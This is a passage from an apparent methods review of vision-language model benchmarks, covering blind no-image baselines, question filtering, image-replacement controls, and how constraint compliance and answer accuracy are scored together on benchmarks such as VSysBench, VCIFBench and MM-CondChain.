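Asadi and colleagues divide blind accuracy by normal accuracy, which doesn't remove the effect of chance. They report that models keep 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average when the images are missing. GPT-5.1's ratio on MicroVQA is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both figures first would reduce it to 57%. On a yes-or-no test, a model that guessed at random without the images and scored 70% with them would also have a ratio of 50 / 70, or 71%.

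### Why a small gap is hard to interpret

Singla and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of a question's wording from that of the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 images. It based the first on the original question, the second on a set of simpler questions about the image, and the third on the original question together with simpler questions from a chat. For the fourth, it received only the image and an instruction not to describe what the image shows. Because the images are the same, differences in accuracy must come from the questions.

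The table shows the results for InternVL3.5-8B on three of the five kinds of question.

| Question | With image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark question | 50.2% | 6.7% | 43.5 points |
| From the original and simpler questions | 36.1% | 9.4% | 26.7 points |
| From the image alone | 15.9% | 3.7% | 12.2 points |

The questions written from the image alone should reveal the least, and the model's accuracy without the image was lowest on them. But withholding the image also changed its accuracy least on these questions, because it got most of them wrong even with the image. They were also difficult for the model that wrote them, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its reference answers.

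A small difference can therefore mean that the image was unnecessary or that the model couldn't use it. Joshi and colleagues measured the difference for nine skills. It was 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for locating objects, but only 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. They attribute the small differences to guessing from the text. This explanation is convincing for mathematics, where many questions state the whole problem in words. It is less certain for spatial reasoning, because a model that improved from 75% without the image to 90% with it would show nearly the same difference as one that improved from 15% to 30%. Joshi and colleagues also discarded 42% of their spatial questions because of poor labels, ambiguity or, most often, images with too little detail, so some of the models may have had no useful image to work from.

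### Telling the model that the image is missing

In a no-image run, researchers can leave the prompt unchanged, or they can tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. The second approach seems fairer and should prevent refusals. Asadi and colleagues compared the two on GPT-5.1. For the second, they told the model that the image was gone and asked it to "take your best guess based on your knowledge" and explain its choice.

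GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was asked to guess without the image than when it was given the unchanged prompt. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, the unchanged prompt gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and equal in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answers more cautiously when told the image is missing, and that the unchanged prompt leads it to use patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when asked to guess. The comparison covers only one model, and the request for an explanation may also have affected the results, but it suggests that asking for a guess can underestimate how well a model does without the image. VC-IFEval avoids this problem by using the same prompt with and without the image, though the model may refuse to answer when the image is missing, which could distort the comparison.

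Neither version finds the best possible blind response. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions. Its score is closer than that of an ordinary no-image run to the blind pass rate defined earlier, which assumes a responder that knows the pool of possible images. Even if models fail an item without the image, another model that has learned the benchmark's patterns may still pass it without the image.

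### Removing the questions that models can guess

Several of these researchers used no-image runs to clean up existing benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues removed 9,465 questions, about 41% of the total, because their five models answered them correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. Joshi and colleagues ran 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. For most open-ended questions, one correct answer without the image from any model was enough for removal, while multiple-choice questions had a higher threshold. Of their general visual questions, 72% failed this test.

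The higher threshold is necessary because, with many models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. If *M* models choose at random among *N* options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)*ᴹ*. With 27 models and four options, this is more than 99.9%, so a rule that removed every question any model got right would remove almost all of them, even those that depended on the image.

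Asadi and colleagues used a strict rule for multiple-choice questions, though with only three models. They removed every question that any of the models answered correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of each of three benchmarks. MicroVQA questions have five options, so three models choosing at random would eliminate about 49% of them. The three models actually eliminated 77%, which suggests they can guess better than chance, but much of the removal could be luck.

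The filter also changes what the benchmark measures, because it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone. Many of these questions probably have a tempting wrong answer, and a model that still chooses it when shown the image will score below chance. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random choice. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered set only to compare the models used in the filtering.

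Filtering sometimes changes how models rank. Asadi and colleagues found that it changed the order of models on two of the three benchmarks they studied. In MMGist, where Yuan and colleagues also removed very easy and faulty questions, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Guessing can therefore inflate scores considerably without changing which model ranks first, especially when the models differ widely in ability.

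### Applying no-image runs to constraints

None of these studies tested compliance with constraints. Blind accuracy on AI2D can't predict how often an open-ended description would satisfy six conditions, and a model writing a description has no answer options to choose from. However, prompts in constraint benchmarks are often much longer than these questions and can reveal more about the image, as the examples from VC-IFEval's training set showed.

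The invented images also undermine VC-IFEval's comparison. Its judge looks for details that plausibly come from visual evidence, but models produce such details even without an image. When asked how many people were in a crowd photograph that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro answered "ninety-eight". Specific numbers and colors are therefore poor evidence that a model used the image, unless someone checks them against it.

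VC-IFEval already has what it needs for a better comparison. Its direct judge sees the image and checks each constraint, so it could check the no-image response in the same way. In the notation used earlier, *v*(*r*, *I*) is 1 if response *r* satisfies a constraint for image *I* and 0 if it doesn't. For an item with *K* constraints, the gain from the image is:

gain = (1 / *K*) × Σ [*vₖ*(*r* with image, *I*) − *vₖ*(*r* without image, *I*)]

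Both checks use the real image, although the model was given it only once. The table gives invented verdicts for the six constraints on the busy street.

| Constraint | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of people and vehicles on the left | pass | fail |
| Crowd density in foreground and background | pass | pass |
| Viewpoint of the police officer | pass | pass |
| Color contrast between street lights and sky | pass | fail |
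| Number of vehicles | fail | fail |
| How the light and atmosphere convey vibrancy | pass | pass |

The model satisfies five of the six constraints with the image and three without it, a gain of two constraints, or 33 percentage points. The verdict "Influenced" would not show that the image made no difference to the other four. Three of those were easy to satisfy without the image, and the vehicle count was too hard even with it. If several models satisfied the constraint on the officer's viewpoint without the image, the developers would know that it needed rewriting or a stricter check.

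Unlike the influence score, the gain can be negative. For example, a model may write a longer response when it has the image and exceed a word limit that its vague blind response had met. Withholding the image should make little difference to whether a model meets text-only constraints, so a large gain or loss on them suggests that the two responses differ in more than their access to visual facts.

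The direct judge's errors would still affect the results, and refusals would still need separate treatment because they fail most constraints. The method would double the number of direct judgments, but it would measure whether the image led to better constraint satisfaction, which is VC-IFEval's stated purpose.

### Replacing the image

A no-image run can't detect every use of the image. For example, a prompt might ask for a description of a fruit bowl that includes the color of the bananas, which are yellow in the image. A model that looks carefully will write "yellow" with the image and probably guess "yellow" without it, and so will a model that ignores the image. If the bananas in the image were red, the two models would give different answers. Replacing the image can therefore detect uses of it that removing it can't, and different kinds of replacement test different things.

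| Image supplied | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| None | Can the model satisfy the constraint from the prompt alone? |
| Plain gray | Can it do so when the input still includes an image? |
| Unrelated | Does it follow the prompt's account of the scene when the image contradicts it? |
| Another that fits the prompt | Does the response change to match the new image? |
| Edited version | Does the response depend on one particular detail? |
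| Unexpected content | Does the model report what is visible when the usual answer would be wrong? |

Some models can't run without an image. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models and gave the eight with this limitation a uniform gray image of the original size. Their accuracy was 49–54%, close to chance. The other twelve received only text and scored 51–60%, but they were mostly stronger models, so this doesn't show whether gray images and missing images have different effects. A gray image keeps the input in its normal form, but a capable model may output only that the picture is blank, which brings back the problem of refusals.

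An unrelated image makes the conflict with the prompt more obvious. If the prompt asks about chefs and the photograph shows a beach, a model that describes chefs at work is following the text. A good response would point out the mismatch, but an ordinary constraint check might fail it for not describing the kitchen, so this control needs its own scoring rule. It tests how a model handles a faulty request more than whether it recognizes the details of a suitable image.

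Swapping in another suitable image, as in MMVP's paired questions, is more informative for constraints with a definite answer. If one photograph shows a street with five vehicles and another shows one with eight, a model that uses the images should answer "five" and then "eight".

If the checker tests each response against both images, the swap can also catch hedged answers such as "at least five vehicles", which is true of both streets. To earn credit, a response would have to pass with its own image and fail with the other. This rule works for counts, positions and text in the image, if the correct answers differ between the two images. It doesn't work for prohibitions that a response can obey for every image, such as VSysBench's ban on real names.

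Photographs of two different streets vary in many ways, so if a model's response changes between them, it is unclear which difference caused the change. Editing an image can isolate one detail. If an editor removes a single car from the street with eight vehicles, the correct count becomes seven and nearly everything else stays the same. A model that still writes "eight" has missed the detail or guessed. A model that writes "seven" for both images miscounted at least once, but a test using only the edited image would mark it correct.

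VC-IFEval used Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, to alter the main objects in some of its training images, but only 46.2% of the edits succeeded. Newer tools are likely to do better, but an edit can leave visible traces or change more than intended. For a benchmark, a person would need to confirm that the correct answer had changed and that the prompt still fitted the image.

The usual guess from general knowledge is wrong when an image shows something unexpected, such as a green toilet or a bowl of red bananas, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the image. V-FAT, a 2026 benchmark, uses such images. In a test on unfamiliar sources, Singla and colleagues included 27 questions from WHOOPS!, a collection of images that defy common sense.

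Failures on images with unusual content, such as a bowl of red bananas, are harder to generalize from. A model may recognize yellow bananas but call red ones yellow because bananas are usually yellow. This error matters to a user whose photograph is unusual, but its rate on deliberately strange images would overstate how often it happens with everyday ones. A model could also learn from such a benchmark to report oddities in ordinary photographs. Pairing each strange image with an ordinary version and the same prompt would catch both errors, because the model would have to write "red" for one bowl and "yellow" for the other.

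## Scoring several constraints and the correct answer together

A response can receive half a dozen verdicts, one for each constraint and often another for whether the answer is correct. Benchmarks combine these verdicts in different ways, and the method can change both the models' scores and their ranking.

### Constraints and whole instructions

The two usual summaries are the share of constraints satisfied and the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied. IFEval calls these instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. Prompt-level accuracy can be much lower. If a prompt has five constraints and a model satisfies each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all five 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. With ten constraints, the figure is 35%.

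The more useful summary depends on how the response will be used. A program that parses JSON may reject a whole response because one key is missing, but a person reading a description of a street may not mind if it runs three words over the limit.

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports both measures for ten models on 306 instructions about short videos. Its 40 constraint types cover content, format, style and structure. Programs check some of them, and GPT-5 judges the rest.

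| Model | Constraints satisfied | Instructions satisfied in full | Failed instructions with only one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.6% | 52.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 52.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9% | 27.1% | 53.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 74.0% | 29.4% | 48.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.4% | 5.6% | 22.5% |

The two measures rank some models differently. Qwen3-VL-8B satisfies slightly more constraints than MiniCPM-o-4.5 but completes fewer instructions, because its violations are spread over more of them.

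The last column gives the share of near misses, which is more than 73% for Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4. Xu, Wu and Chang conclude that strong models often come close to full compliance while weaker ones suffer "cascading failures". However, almost the same pattern would appear if constraints failed independently. The instructions average about five constraints. A model that passed each of five independent constraints 87% of the time would fail half of the instructions, and 74% of those failures would involve a single violation. At a pass rate of 74%, the share of near misses would be 50%. Only InternVL3.5-8B departs clearly from this pattern, but it has more near misses than the 13% predicted, whereas cascades would produce fewer. The near-miss rate therefore adds little information beyond the constraint pass rate.

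The same arithmetic explains most of the effect of adding constraints. Across the ten models, the share of instructions fully satisfied falls from 57.1% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight, although only 12 instructions have eight. If constraints were independent, these figures would correspond to pass rates of about 76% and 72% per constraint, so each constraint would be only slightly harder to satisfy when there are eight.

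Some constraints interfere with each other. The pass rate for sentence counts fell from 90% in instructions with at most three constraints to 70% in those with at least six, and the rate for valid CSV tables fell from 80% to 61%. Xu, Wu and Chang found that models often exceeded a length limit to include a required visual detail, or left out the detail to stay within the limit. Other constraints had higher pass rates in instructions with more constraints. For example, the rate for leaving out specified content rose from 35% to 53%, probably because the two groups of instructions contain different videos and tasks.

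Partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. VCIFBench has a separate set of 100 instructions whose constraints conflict, so no response can satisfy them all. One requires the response to mention visible ingredients but allows noun phrases to refer only to people or utensils. The ten models pointed out the conflict in 60 of 1,000 responses. Of 152 well-formed responses examined more closely, 60.5% satisfied a convenient subset of the constraints and ignored or broke the others. Scoring by the share of constraints satisfied would give these responses substantial credit, while a response that explained the conflict and asked which constraint to drop might get none. VCIFBench avoids this by scoring the impossible instructions separately, according to whether the model detects the conflict.

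### Compliance and correctness

Satisfying every constraint doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In VSysBench's question about the fruit next to the plums, a response can name the orange correctly but leave out the required location tags, or use the tags properly but call the fruit a banana. A user who needs tagged data can't use the first response as it stands but could easily repair it, while the second response looks finished even though its answer is wrong.

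A combined score can hide this difference in ordinary image benchmarks too. *MM-IFEval-Pro* notes that general tests of visual ability often contain implicit format instructions, so a program may mark a correct answer as wrong because it can't extract it.

Yeo and Kim therefore calculate three rates for VSysBench:

- The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of responses that satisfy the constraint. A response passes if the judge's compliance score is at least 0.8 out of 1.
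- Task accuracy (TA) measures how often the model answers the question correctly, whether or not it satisfies the constraint.
- The joint satisfaction rate (JSR) is the share of responses that do both.

The table applies them to four invented responses to the fruit question.

| Response | Constraint satisfied | Answer correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, with tags | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange, without tags | 0 | 1 | 0 |
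| Banana, with tags | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lemon, with tags | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | CSR = 75% | TA = 50% | JSR = 25% |

The joint rate can't be calculated from the other two. If the second response had included the tags and the fourth had left them out, CSR and TA would still be 75% and 50%, but JSR would be 50%. VC-IFEval's hybrid score adds its two parts, so a response can get half the credit for one of them alone, while under JSR it would get none. A low JSR doesn't show whether a model has trouble with formats or with images, so it is most useful alongside the two separate rates.

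Yeo and Kim's fourth metric, cross-constraint sensitivity, measures how results vary between constraints. VSysBench suits this comparison because it attaches an average of 4.4 different constraints to each image question. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the constrained prompts correctly. One might answer the same 60% of questions correctly under every constraint and fail the rest. The other might answer every question correctly under three of five constraints and fail under the other two. The first model probably has trouble with particular images or questions, and the second with particular constraints.

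### Separate scores in MMIFEvol

*MMIFEvol*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, also scores the answer and the constraint separately. A judge model gives each response 0, 25, 75 or 100 points for accuracy, regardless of format and style, and does the same for constraint following, regardless of whether the answer is right. The accuracy metric excludes creative tasks, which have no single correct answer. A third metric, preference, is the share of responses that the judge prefers to a reference answer for completeness, fluency and tone.

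The failures that Wang and colleagues print show how the two main scores can diverge.

| Request | Reference answer | Model's answer | Accuracy | Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the giraffes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Say where the truck is, in JSON | front | box coordinates | 0 | 100 |
| Name the colors in five words | red, yellow, green, blue, white | green, orange, yellow, red | 75 | 25 |
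| Give the text in one word | Fisketorvet | Shopping Center | 0 | 0 |

Separate scores also show what goes wrong when instructions get longer. Wang and colleagues compared instructions containing one task and one constraint with instructions that combined several such pairs. On the longer instructions, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell only from 66.9 to 64.6, but its following score fell from 72.7 to 39.9. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 8.5 points of accuracy but only 2.0 of following. A combined score would show that both models got worse, but not which problem a developer needs to fix in each.

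Small differences between these scores deserve less trust because the paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's following score on single-task instructions as 82.8 in one table and 67.1 in another, without explaining the discrepancy. MMIFEvol also has no joint score, so it doesn't show how often a model both follows the constraints and answers correctly in the same response.

### Format and content in IF-VidCap

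*IF-VIDCAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,400 instructions for captioning videos, with an average of six constraints each. It divides the constraints into two groups. Format constraints cover properties such as length, lists and JSON. To check them, a language model extracts the relevant text and a program tests it. Content constraints specify what the caption should say about the video.

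To check content, a judge model reads the caption and answers prepared questions about it. One instruction is to list the items the main character is carrying. The judge first answers whether the caption tries to list them, then picks the item it describes from several options, such as a kettle, a dagger or a bag with a blue light. The program compares the judge's choice with the recorded answer, so the judge never has to interpret the video.

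This method makes correctness part of the content constraint. A caption fails whether it ignores an instruction by leaving out the bag or misidentifies the bag as a dagger. VSysBench would count the dagger as a wrong answer but could still credit the caption for following the constraint.

All the leading models handle format better than content. Gemini-2.5-Pro satisfied every format constraint in 74.4% of instructions, every content constraint in 35.2%, and both in 27.8%. Ten untrained undergraduates, whose results Li and colleagues merged, also did worse on content, scoring 78.3% on format, 33.9% on content and 31.9% on both. Their low content score suggests that some content questions are very strict or cover details a person wouldn't think to mention, so poor video understanding doesn't explain all of a model's failures on them.

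Measures with the same purpose can give different numbers. VCIFBench pools all constraints, so an instruction with eight constraints counts four times as much as one with two. IF-VidCap calculates the share of constraints satisfied for each instruction, then averages those shares. If a model satisfies both constraints in one instruction and four of eight in another, it scores 6 / 10 = 60% by VCIFBench's method and (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75% by IF-VidCap's.

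### Results for 16 models

Yeo and Kim tested 16 models on VSysBench. In the main condition, which they call aligned, the user's request is compatible with the system message. The next section discusses a second condition, in which the user tells the model to ignore the constraint. The aligned joint score ranged from 2.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, so even the best model gave a correct and compliant response less than half the time. GPT-5.4-Nano scored 22.2%, close to the much older GPT-4o at 24.2%.

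The table shows all three rates for seven of the models, with GPT-5-Mini as judge. The fourth column is CSR multiplied by TA, the joint score a model would have if satisfying the constraint were unrelated to answering correctly.

| Model | CSR | TA | CSR × TA | JSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.1% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47.8% | 35.9% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 40.3% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
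| GPT-5.4-Mini | 76.0% | 42.8% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 50.8% | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 48.4% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

The last two columns differ by less than two points for every model, so knowing whether a model satisfies the constraint barely helps predict whether its answer to the same prompt is right. If models often gave up a correct answer to satisfy the constraint, the joint score would be clearly lower than the product. A trade-off could still exist if difficult prompts caused both kinds of failure, because that would raise the joint score and offset the drop.

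IF-VidCap shows a similar pattern. If Gemini-2.5-Pro's successes on format and content were independent, it would satisfy both 26.2% of the time, and its actual rate was 27.8%. Wang and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between accuracy and following constraints for Gemini 2.0 Flash on their easiest tasks, but a negative correlation for LLaVA-NeXT on tasks about physical properties such as color and number. So a high compliance score is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

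On VSysBench, extra reasoning before the answer raised the joint scores of the GPT-5.4 models in nearly all categories but often lowered those of the Claude models. Yeo and Kim suggest that differences in training explain this.

### Why accuracy falls under a constraint

VSysBench's system messages lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 83.1% to 52.4% on the same images and questions. The model may have read the images less well, read them equally well but expressed the answer badly, or given correct answers that the judge rejected.

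The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge, as the earlier comparison of three judges showed. Many of the constraints make a correct answer harder for a strict judge to recognize, for example by requiring Korean, banning ordinary words such as "car", or requiring technical terms in place of everyday ones.

How partly correct answers are scored could also affect the comparison. The questions come from *MM-Vet v2* (2024), which originally used GPT-4 to give each answer a score from 0 to 1. An answer worth 0.6 adds 0.6 to an average, but adds nothing if the grader counts only answers above a threshold such as 0.8. A fair comparison needs the same judge and the same rule for the default and constrained responses. The baseline also depends on the grading. GPT-4o scored 71.0% in the original study and 76.6% in Yeo and Kim's.

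Research on text-only models has found that requiring a format lowers scores partly through grading errors and partly by making the answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On mathematics problems, their automatic extraction missed correct answers inside the markup and so exaggerated the loss. Grading with a judge model instead reduced the measured loss but didn't remove it. On writing tasks, scores stayed almost as low when they removed the LaTeX markup and judged the text again, so the writing itself had become worse.

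Separating the task from the formatting recovered much of the loss. Qwen3-32B's writing score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely first and then converted the text. The model could do the task, but had difficulty writing and formatting at the same time.

These losses were concentrated in weaker models. Lee and colleagues found almost none in three recent closed models when they requested a format without forcing the output to follow it. Similarly, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a JSON requirement lowered a Claude Haiku model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 36.2 points and GPT-4o's by 12.2. If stronger models also lose less on image tasks, the 31-point fall for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models in the test, seems too large to come from formatting difficulty alone. However, VSysBench's constraints are more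 varied than these formats and may interfere more with the answer.

The clearest evidence of a real drop in a vision-language model's accuracy comes from medicine. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had MedGemma-27b-it classify images of colorectal tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three most likely types with their probabilities, and the other asked for a probability for each of the nine. Asking for all nine lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on one set of images and by 13.4 points on images from another medical center. The comparison used only images for which both prompts produced a usable answer, so unreadable responses didn't cause the drop.

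The second prompt also prohibited commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer, and this prohibition lowered accuracy, not the longer list. When Sinhal and colleagues removed it and still requested nine probabilities, accuracy rose by about 19 points on both sets. Without the prohibition, changing the number of types had no detectable effect. A constraint on output can therefore change which answer a vision-language model gives. The model could still see the relevant features, since a different instruction restored its accuracy on the same images. A strict length limit or a JSON-only rule in VSysBench might have a similar effect if it stops the model from working out its answer in the response.

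A constraint can also change how the model interprets the question. In MMIFEvol, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about physical properties was 81.9 when the constraint concerned style but 7.0 when it concerned a format such as JSON. The truck example suggests one reason. When asked for a location in JSON, the model gave bounding-box coordinates, a common way to report locations in that format, but the reference answer was "front". The coordinates may have been right, but the response got no credit for accuracy.

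*CCRV-Bench* (2026), which tests causal reasoning about images, found that the average score of 14 models fell from 85.7% to 71.3% under constraints. For 12 of them, worse causal answers lowered the score more than the further loss from broken constraints did. Gemini-3.5-Flash lost 29.7 points on the answer and GPT-5.5 lost 10.4, although their scores without constraints were nearly the same. Many constrained answers failed to connect the relevant objects with the physical mechanism and the conclusion. Those answers are worse, but a model may omit a step in an explanation even when it has recognized everything it needed in the image.

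Strict grading probably caused a large part of the fall in scores on VSysBench, and a real loss of accuracy probably caused some of the rest. Little of the evidence points to worse perception. Two further tests could help separate these causes. In the first, GPT-5-Mini would grade VSysBench's own reference responses, which GPT-5.1 has already confirmed contain the correct answers. If GPT-5-Mini accepted only 70% of them, a model that answered equally well would also score about 70%. In the second, the tested models would restate their answers in a few plain words after giving the constrained response. If accuracy returned to its original level, the models had read the images correctly.

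### Joint scores by category

The joint score also varies across VSysBench's five constraint categories. The last row gives the unweighted average of the 16 models' individual scores.

| Model | Format | Style | Background knowledge | Content control | Visual processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.3% | 44.9% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
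| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.7% | 27.6% | 26.8% | 34.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 24.3% | 21.9% | 25.4% | 23.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| Average of 16 | 25.2% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 25.3% | 16.8% |

Yeo and Kim write in their abstract that visual constraints are the hardest category for every model. In the aligned condition, this is true of 14 of the 16 models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on background knowledge than on visual constraints. Their gaps are only 1.1 and 2.0 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 400 samples per category, so the results don't show which of the two categories is harder for these models.

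Visual constraints separate weak models from strong ones more sharply than the other categories do. GPT-5.4 scored about 1.8 times as high as GPT-5.4-Nano on format and about 2.5 times as high on visual processing. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored zero on visual processing.

Dependence on the image may not explain the visual category's low scores. About 57% of the content-control samples also have constraints that depend on the image, yet content control has the highest average score. The visual category differs in that its constraints often apply repeatedly within one response. A model may have to number every object or tag every location, and a single omission can break the constraint. The extra statements also give it more chances to contradict the correct answer. Separate compliance and accuracy rates for each category would show which of these problems lowers the joint score.

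## Images that determine which instruction applies

An image can determine both which instruction a model should follow and whether a response complies with it. Yeo and Kim describe a system message that requires a persona only when the image shows a person. Another rule in VSysBench requires JSON if the image is a document and plain text otherwise.

Let *c*(*I*) be true if image *I* meets the condition, and let *v*_A and *v*_B be the checks for the two branches. The check for the whole constraint is:

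*v*(*r*, *I*) = *v*_A(*r*) if *c*(*I*) is true, and *v*_B(*r*) otherwise

An instruction can require JSON when the image is a document and forbid it otherwise. A program can check whether a response is JSON without the image, but the correct format depends on the image, so a JSON response passes for a scanned invoice and fails for a photograph of a beach. Once a person has recorded which images are documents, a program can check the responses with a rule. Few constraints on open-ended responses depend on the image and are also this easy to check.

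### Four steps and four ways to fail

Suppose the instruction is "If the photograph shows a person, describe it as a tour guide would. Otherwise, list the objects in bullet points." The model has to determine whether the photograph shows a person, choose the matching instruction, follow it and ignore the other. The table gives invented responses to a photograph of a park with a woman on a distant bench.

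| Response | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Lists a bench, a tree and a pond | Recognizing the condition |
| Lists a bench, a tree and a woman | Choosing the branch |
| Writes "Welcome to the park!" and continues like an encyclopedia | Carrying out the branch |
| Describes the park as a guide, then adds a bulleted list | Leaving the other branch alone |

The diagnosis for the first response is uncertain, because the model may have detected the woman but omitted her from its response. Asking the model separately whether the photograph shows a person would help settle this.

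A checker can easily miss a response that carries out both branches. If it tests only the branch that applies, a response with both a guided tour and a list of objects can pass whether or not the photograph shows a person. The checker also has to test that the response doesn't carry out the other branch. A choice between JSON and plain text avoids this problem, because a whole response can't be both.

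### Why both outcomes must occur

A model that always writes as a tour guide, and does it well, can get almost any score, depending on the photographs.

| Photographs with / without a person | Overall accuracy | Mean of the two branch accuracies | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 80 / 20 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If every photograph shows a person, a model that always follows the instruction for photographs with people can't be distinguished from one that checks whether a person is present. Including photographs without people reveals the difference. The harmonic mean of the scores on the two branches is zero if a model fails one branch completely.

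VSysBench has 95 samples with conditional branches and 68 in which a number, such as a count of boxes, determines the output. No two samples in the same sub-category share a system message, so the benchmark never tests identical wording on two images with opposite outcomes. Yeo and Kim don't report separate scores for these samples, so their results can't show whether models prefer one branch.

*MM-CondChain* (2026) tests both outcomes by keeping the image the same and changing a condition. Each of its 975 items contains a chain of conditions about a photograph, a chart or a series of app screens. If all the conditions hold, the model answers a final question. If one fails, the model stops there and answers a different question. Each item has two versions with almost the same wording, one where every condition holds and one where a small change makes a condition false. The questions are multiple-choice,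 so scoring needs no judge model.

The benchmark's main metric, Path F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two versions. The table shows results for photographs, with the plain average added for comparison.

| Model | All conditions hold | One condition fails | Plain average | Path F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 13.1% | 52.4% | 22.9% |
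| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 38.9% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 73.9% | 45.0% | 59.4% | 55.9% |

GPT-4o's plain average is slightly higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, but its Path F1 is less than half as high. *MM-CondChain* concludes that models tend to respond as if conditions hold. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but Gemini-2.5-Pro tends to respond as if conditions do not hold.

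The two versions also differ in difficulty. A model can answer correctly when all the conditions hold by skipping them and going straight to the last question. If a condition fails, it has to identify which one. GPT-4o's 83.9% is therefore poor evidence that it checked the conditions.

### Conditional instructions about videos

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Video-IFBench*, compare conditional instructions with ordinary ones. Their benchmark has about 1,500 samples based on more than 700 videos, with four types of instruction:

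- Single instructions have one task and 1 to 15 constraints.
- Multi instructions have at least two tasks but usually few constraints.
- Selection instructions have several branches, and the video determines which one applies.
- Nested instructions arrange conditions in a tree, and the model must follow the correct path to a task.

To build the conditions, a model lists timestamped facts about the video, then produces variants of them. Changing "keyboard" to "screen" can make a statement false, and so can changing "pours water" to "does not pour water". Making both kinds of change to a fact produces another true statement. Conditions containing "not" can therefore be true or false, so a model being tested can't identify false conditions from their wording alone. The pipeline ensures that exactly one branch or path is valid, and people check the finished samples.

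The checker first decides whether the response covers the tasks in the instruction that applies. If it doesn't, for example because it follows the wrong instruction, it scores zero even if its formatting is perfect. Otherwise, programs and a judge model check each constraint, and the judge uses recorded evidence for constraints about the video's content. Because the checklist covers only the applicable instruction, a response that also carried out another instruction might pass unless the extra text broke a constraint such as a length limit.

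The table gives the percentage of samples in which the response covers the tasks and satisfies every constraint.

| Model | Single | Multi | Selection | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 48.5 | 52.8 | 44.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 44.6 | 51.1 | 38.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 36.5 | 40.8 | 18.9 | 7.9 |
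| GPT-5.4 | 34.7 | 43.2 | 16.9 | 7.6 |

Most models do much worse on conditional instructions. Gemini-3-Pro is an exception on Selection, perhaps because many Single instructions have long lists of constraints. GPT-5.4 may have scored low partly because it received 50 frames per video, while Gemini-3-Pro received one frame per second. In a ten-minute video, GPT-5.4 received one frame every 12 seconds and could easily have missed the event that determined the correct branch.

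Liu and colleagues conclude from the higher Multi scores that models have less trouble with several tasks than with many constraints. That comparison depends on the judge. When a smaller judge model scored the same responses, the order reversed for Gemini-3-Pro, which got 64.1% on Single and 53.3% on Multi. Most models still scored low on Nested instructions.

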